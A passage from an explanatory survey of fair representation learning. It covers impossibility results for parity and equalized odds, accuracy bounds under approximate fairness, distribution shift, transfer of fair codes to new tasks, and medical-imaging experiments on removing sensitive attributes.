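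To prove this, suppose a feature is present in a share u of smiling people and a share v of the others. Because the feature is independent of sex within each outcome, u and v are the same for women and men. Since 60% of women and 40% of men smile, the feature is present in 0.6u + 0.4v of all women and 0.4u + 0.6v of all men. The feature is also independent of sex overall, so these shares are equal. This is only possible if u = v, meaning the feature is equally common among smiling and non-smiling people. The same argument works for the whole distribution of a code with many dimensions.

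The theorem needs both parity and independence from sex within each outcome. The code in the table satisfies parity and still predicts smiling with 90% accuracy, because it is not independent of sex within each outcome. A perfect predictor has that independence but fails parity by 20 points.

Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem rules out a code that makes every classifier fair by both standards, but it does not rule out a useful code that guarantees parity. Their claim that the result "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed" is therefore too strong for most of the splits in this field. FFVAE aims only at parity, and the bound that Shkabrii and colleagues proved for FairSplit covers only the parity gap.

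### How much signal approximate fairness allows

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate what is possible if both conditions hold only approximately. For a yes-or-no prediction, let ε be the parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. The signal in a group is the difference between its true and false positive rates, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. In each group,

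signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / (difference between the base rates)

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the perfect classifier has ε = 0.2, ρ = 0 and a signal of 1. The classifier in the table has ε = 0, ρ = 0.167 and a signal of 0.83. Both signals are the largest the bound allows. If ε + ρ is at most 0.05, the signal is at most 0.25. For "Attractive", where the base rates differ by 0.4, it would be at most 0.125.

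Developers can take the most informative prediction that has equal error rates for both groups and reduce its signal to any lower level by giving a random share of people a constant answer instead. For instance, if a perfect classifier answers for a random quarter of people and everyone else is recorded as not smiling, the parity gap falls from 20 points to 5 and the signal from 1 to 0.25. Each point cut from the parity gap loses the same amount of accuracy, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to use the result.

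On Adult, COMPAS and census income data from California, Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair encoder: an adversarial one, a variational one and LFR, the method Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013. Most of the resulting classifiers lay well below the bound. Rules that used a randomised threshold for each group followed the bound up to the point where equal error rates allow no more signal. Unlike the encoders, these rules require knowing each new person's group.

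### Other tasks and other populations

The parity guarantee holds only for the population in which the code is independent of sex. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer is unfair on some population. One such population consists of people from one group who receive a positive prediction and people from the other who receive a negative one, which gives a parity gap of 100 points.

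Even the milder changes seen in real data can make the fair part biased. Suppose that 10% of women and 10% of men in the training photographs wear eyeglasses, so a dimension for eyeglasses belongs in the fair part. If 5% of the women and 30% of the men in the next collection wear them, a classifier that uses only this dimension will have a 25-point gap between its positive prediction rates for men and women.

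Parity compares rates within groups, so a change in the groups' sizes alone does not break it. In the paper's example, a bank's training data has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch has 80 and 37 applicants. Parity would still hold at the branch if each group's applicants resembled that group in the training data, but it fails when they differ, as they often will.

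Error rates cause trouble even if the population stays the same. The paper proves that no code can satisfy the following conditions for two different tasks, if the base rates differ between groups for at least one of them:

- The code allows perfect predictions for both tasks.
- Every classifier on the code satisfies equalized odds for both tasks.

A label and its opposite don't count as different tasks here. For one task, a code that contains only the correct answer meets both conditions. A code for two tasks must contain both answers, so a user could present the answer to one task as a prediction for the other. The proof shows that this can be fair in both directions only if the base rates are equal for both tasks. The paper presents its results as a negative answer to the two main open questions that Creager and colleagues raised when they introduced FFVAE.

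Deleting dimensions one by one also has unpredictable effects. When a user only wants accurate predictions, removing a feature can increase or reduce the gap in error rates between groups, depending on the other features. This can happen even if the feature is correlated with neither the group nor the target.

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) measured how well fair codes work on new tasks. It tested codes from five methods that train the encoder with labels for one target, using four other targets in each of two datasets, one from the US census and one with health records. The codes did reasonably well on targets closely related to the original one. They did much worse on weakly related targets, and on the health records some had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained without any fairness method.

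A clean code could not have produced those gaps in the same population, so the codes still contained sensitive information that the original task had not exposed. The accuracy losses occurred because a code that only has to predict one target can discard everything else and, in the extreme, keep only the prediction itself. Adding a reconstruction loss, as VAEs do, helped one method considerably on the weakly related targets but made it worse on the closely related ones.

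### Effective or harmless, but not both

Jones and Glocker judge the removal of sensitive information by two requirements. It is effective if the fair code leaves out sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded. It is harmless if, on the test data, the fair code contains as much information about the target as the full input does. They show that no method can meet both when the training and test data come from the same distribution:

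1. Assume that ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the target. If it encodes sex, then sex must improve the predictions even when the network already knows all the features caused by the target.
2. If leaving out sex does no harm on the test data, then sex must not improve the predictions there.
3. Both can't be true of the same distribution.

The assumption in step 1 describes an ideal network with unlimited data. Real networks may also encode sensitive information that is useless for the task, and removing it need not make predictions worse. "Harm" here means reproducing the labels less accurately, and the labels may carry the prejudices of the people who assigned them, so predicting CelebA's "Attractive" label less accurately is not obviously a loss.

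Experiments support the argument for medical images, where the accuracy of the label usually matters more. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary training with methods that remove sensitive information, using 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye. When the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, an adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups in all eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

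### When removing information helps

Removal can improve accuracy if the link between the sensitive attribute and the target is an artefact of the training data that won't exist in use. Jones and colleagues created such artefacts in one group of patients and then tested on unaltered images. They compared three kinds:

| Kind of bias | What they changed in one group | An example from Jones and Glocker |
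|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The images | Referral policies mean that patients in different places have their scans at different stages of a disease |
| Prevalence | The number of patients with the disease, by dropping images | Unequal access to healthcare links race to a disease |
| Annotation | The labels | A language model derives labels from radiology reports, with different quality in different languages |

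The adversarial method raised the affected group's accuracy only for presentation bias, and only where a classifier could easily tell the groups apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removing sensitive information substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features for the disease and for the group may be more entangled in those images.

Base rates probably explain the failure on prevalence bias. An archive might show a disease in 60% of women and 40% of men only because many images are missing, while the true rate is 50% for both. Signs of the disease are then correlated with sex in the archive, so an encoder that enforces parity has to discard or distort some of them. If, as in the smiling example, a detector using this encoder misses one sixth of the women who have the disease and flags one sixth of the men who don't, it will report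 the disease in 42% of women and 58% of men in actual use. Enforcing parity in the archive would then create a 17-point gap that a perfect detector would not have.

A user therefore needs to know why the attribute and the target are related, which the data alone can't show. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so an expert has to decide which relations to keep. This decision is also hard to test, because a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and Jones and colleagues remark that anyone who had unbiased data could train on it instead.

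### Partial removal, shared blocks and other criteria

Researchers who build splits know about many of these limits, and some design their methods around them. One option is to remove only part of the sensitive information. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, train an encoder with the loss

−α · V(code, target) + (1 − α) · V(code, sensitive attribute)

plus a term that keeps the code close to a standard normal distribution. V is the distance covariance, which is zero only if two variables are independent. A high α keeps more of the information that the target and the sensitive attribute share, and a low α removes more of it. If the two are independent, there is nothing to trade off.

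In a linear example with normally distributed data, Zhou and colleagues take the directions that predict the target and remove the part that lies along the directions that predict the sensitive attribute s. If a smile t has a correlation of 0.8 with s, this leaves t − 0.8s, the fair part from the earlier example, which recognised 70% of smiles and non-smiles correctly. Changing α in the loss adjusts the compromise, but someone still has to choose its value.

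Another option is to give the shared information its own block. *README* (2020) found that the dimensions meant for the sensitive attribute also held information about the target, so deleting them removed that information too. It therefore added a third block for shared information, with a filter like FD-VAE's. *CAD-VAE* later used a similar block. A separate block prevents accidental losses and shows users which information relates to both the target and the sensitive attribute. Zhao and Gordon's bound still applies, since a final classifier that satisfies parity makes at least that many errors wherever its information comes from.

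The last option is to choose a fairness criterion for each task. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proposes equalized odds and accuracy parity, meaning equal error rates across groups, instead of demographic parity. Accuracy parity allows a perfect classifier even when base rates differ. *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (2023) reduces the information the code carries about the sensitive attribute among examples with the same target, to keep predictions accurate.

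These criteria leave the base-rate gap in the predictions, which is reasonable if the difference is real and relevant, but not if it comes from biased labels. Matsui Smola and Smola would choose the criterion based on the setting, for example by comparing error rates when courts use the predictions and selection rates when employers do. Conditioning on the target also requires its labels while the encoder trains, so a company that does this has to choose its tasks before training.
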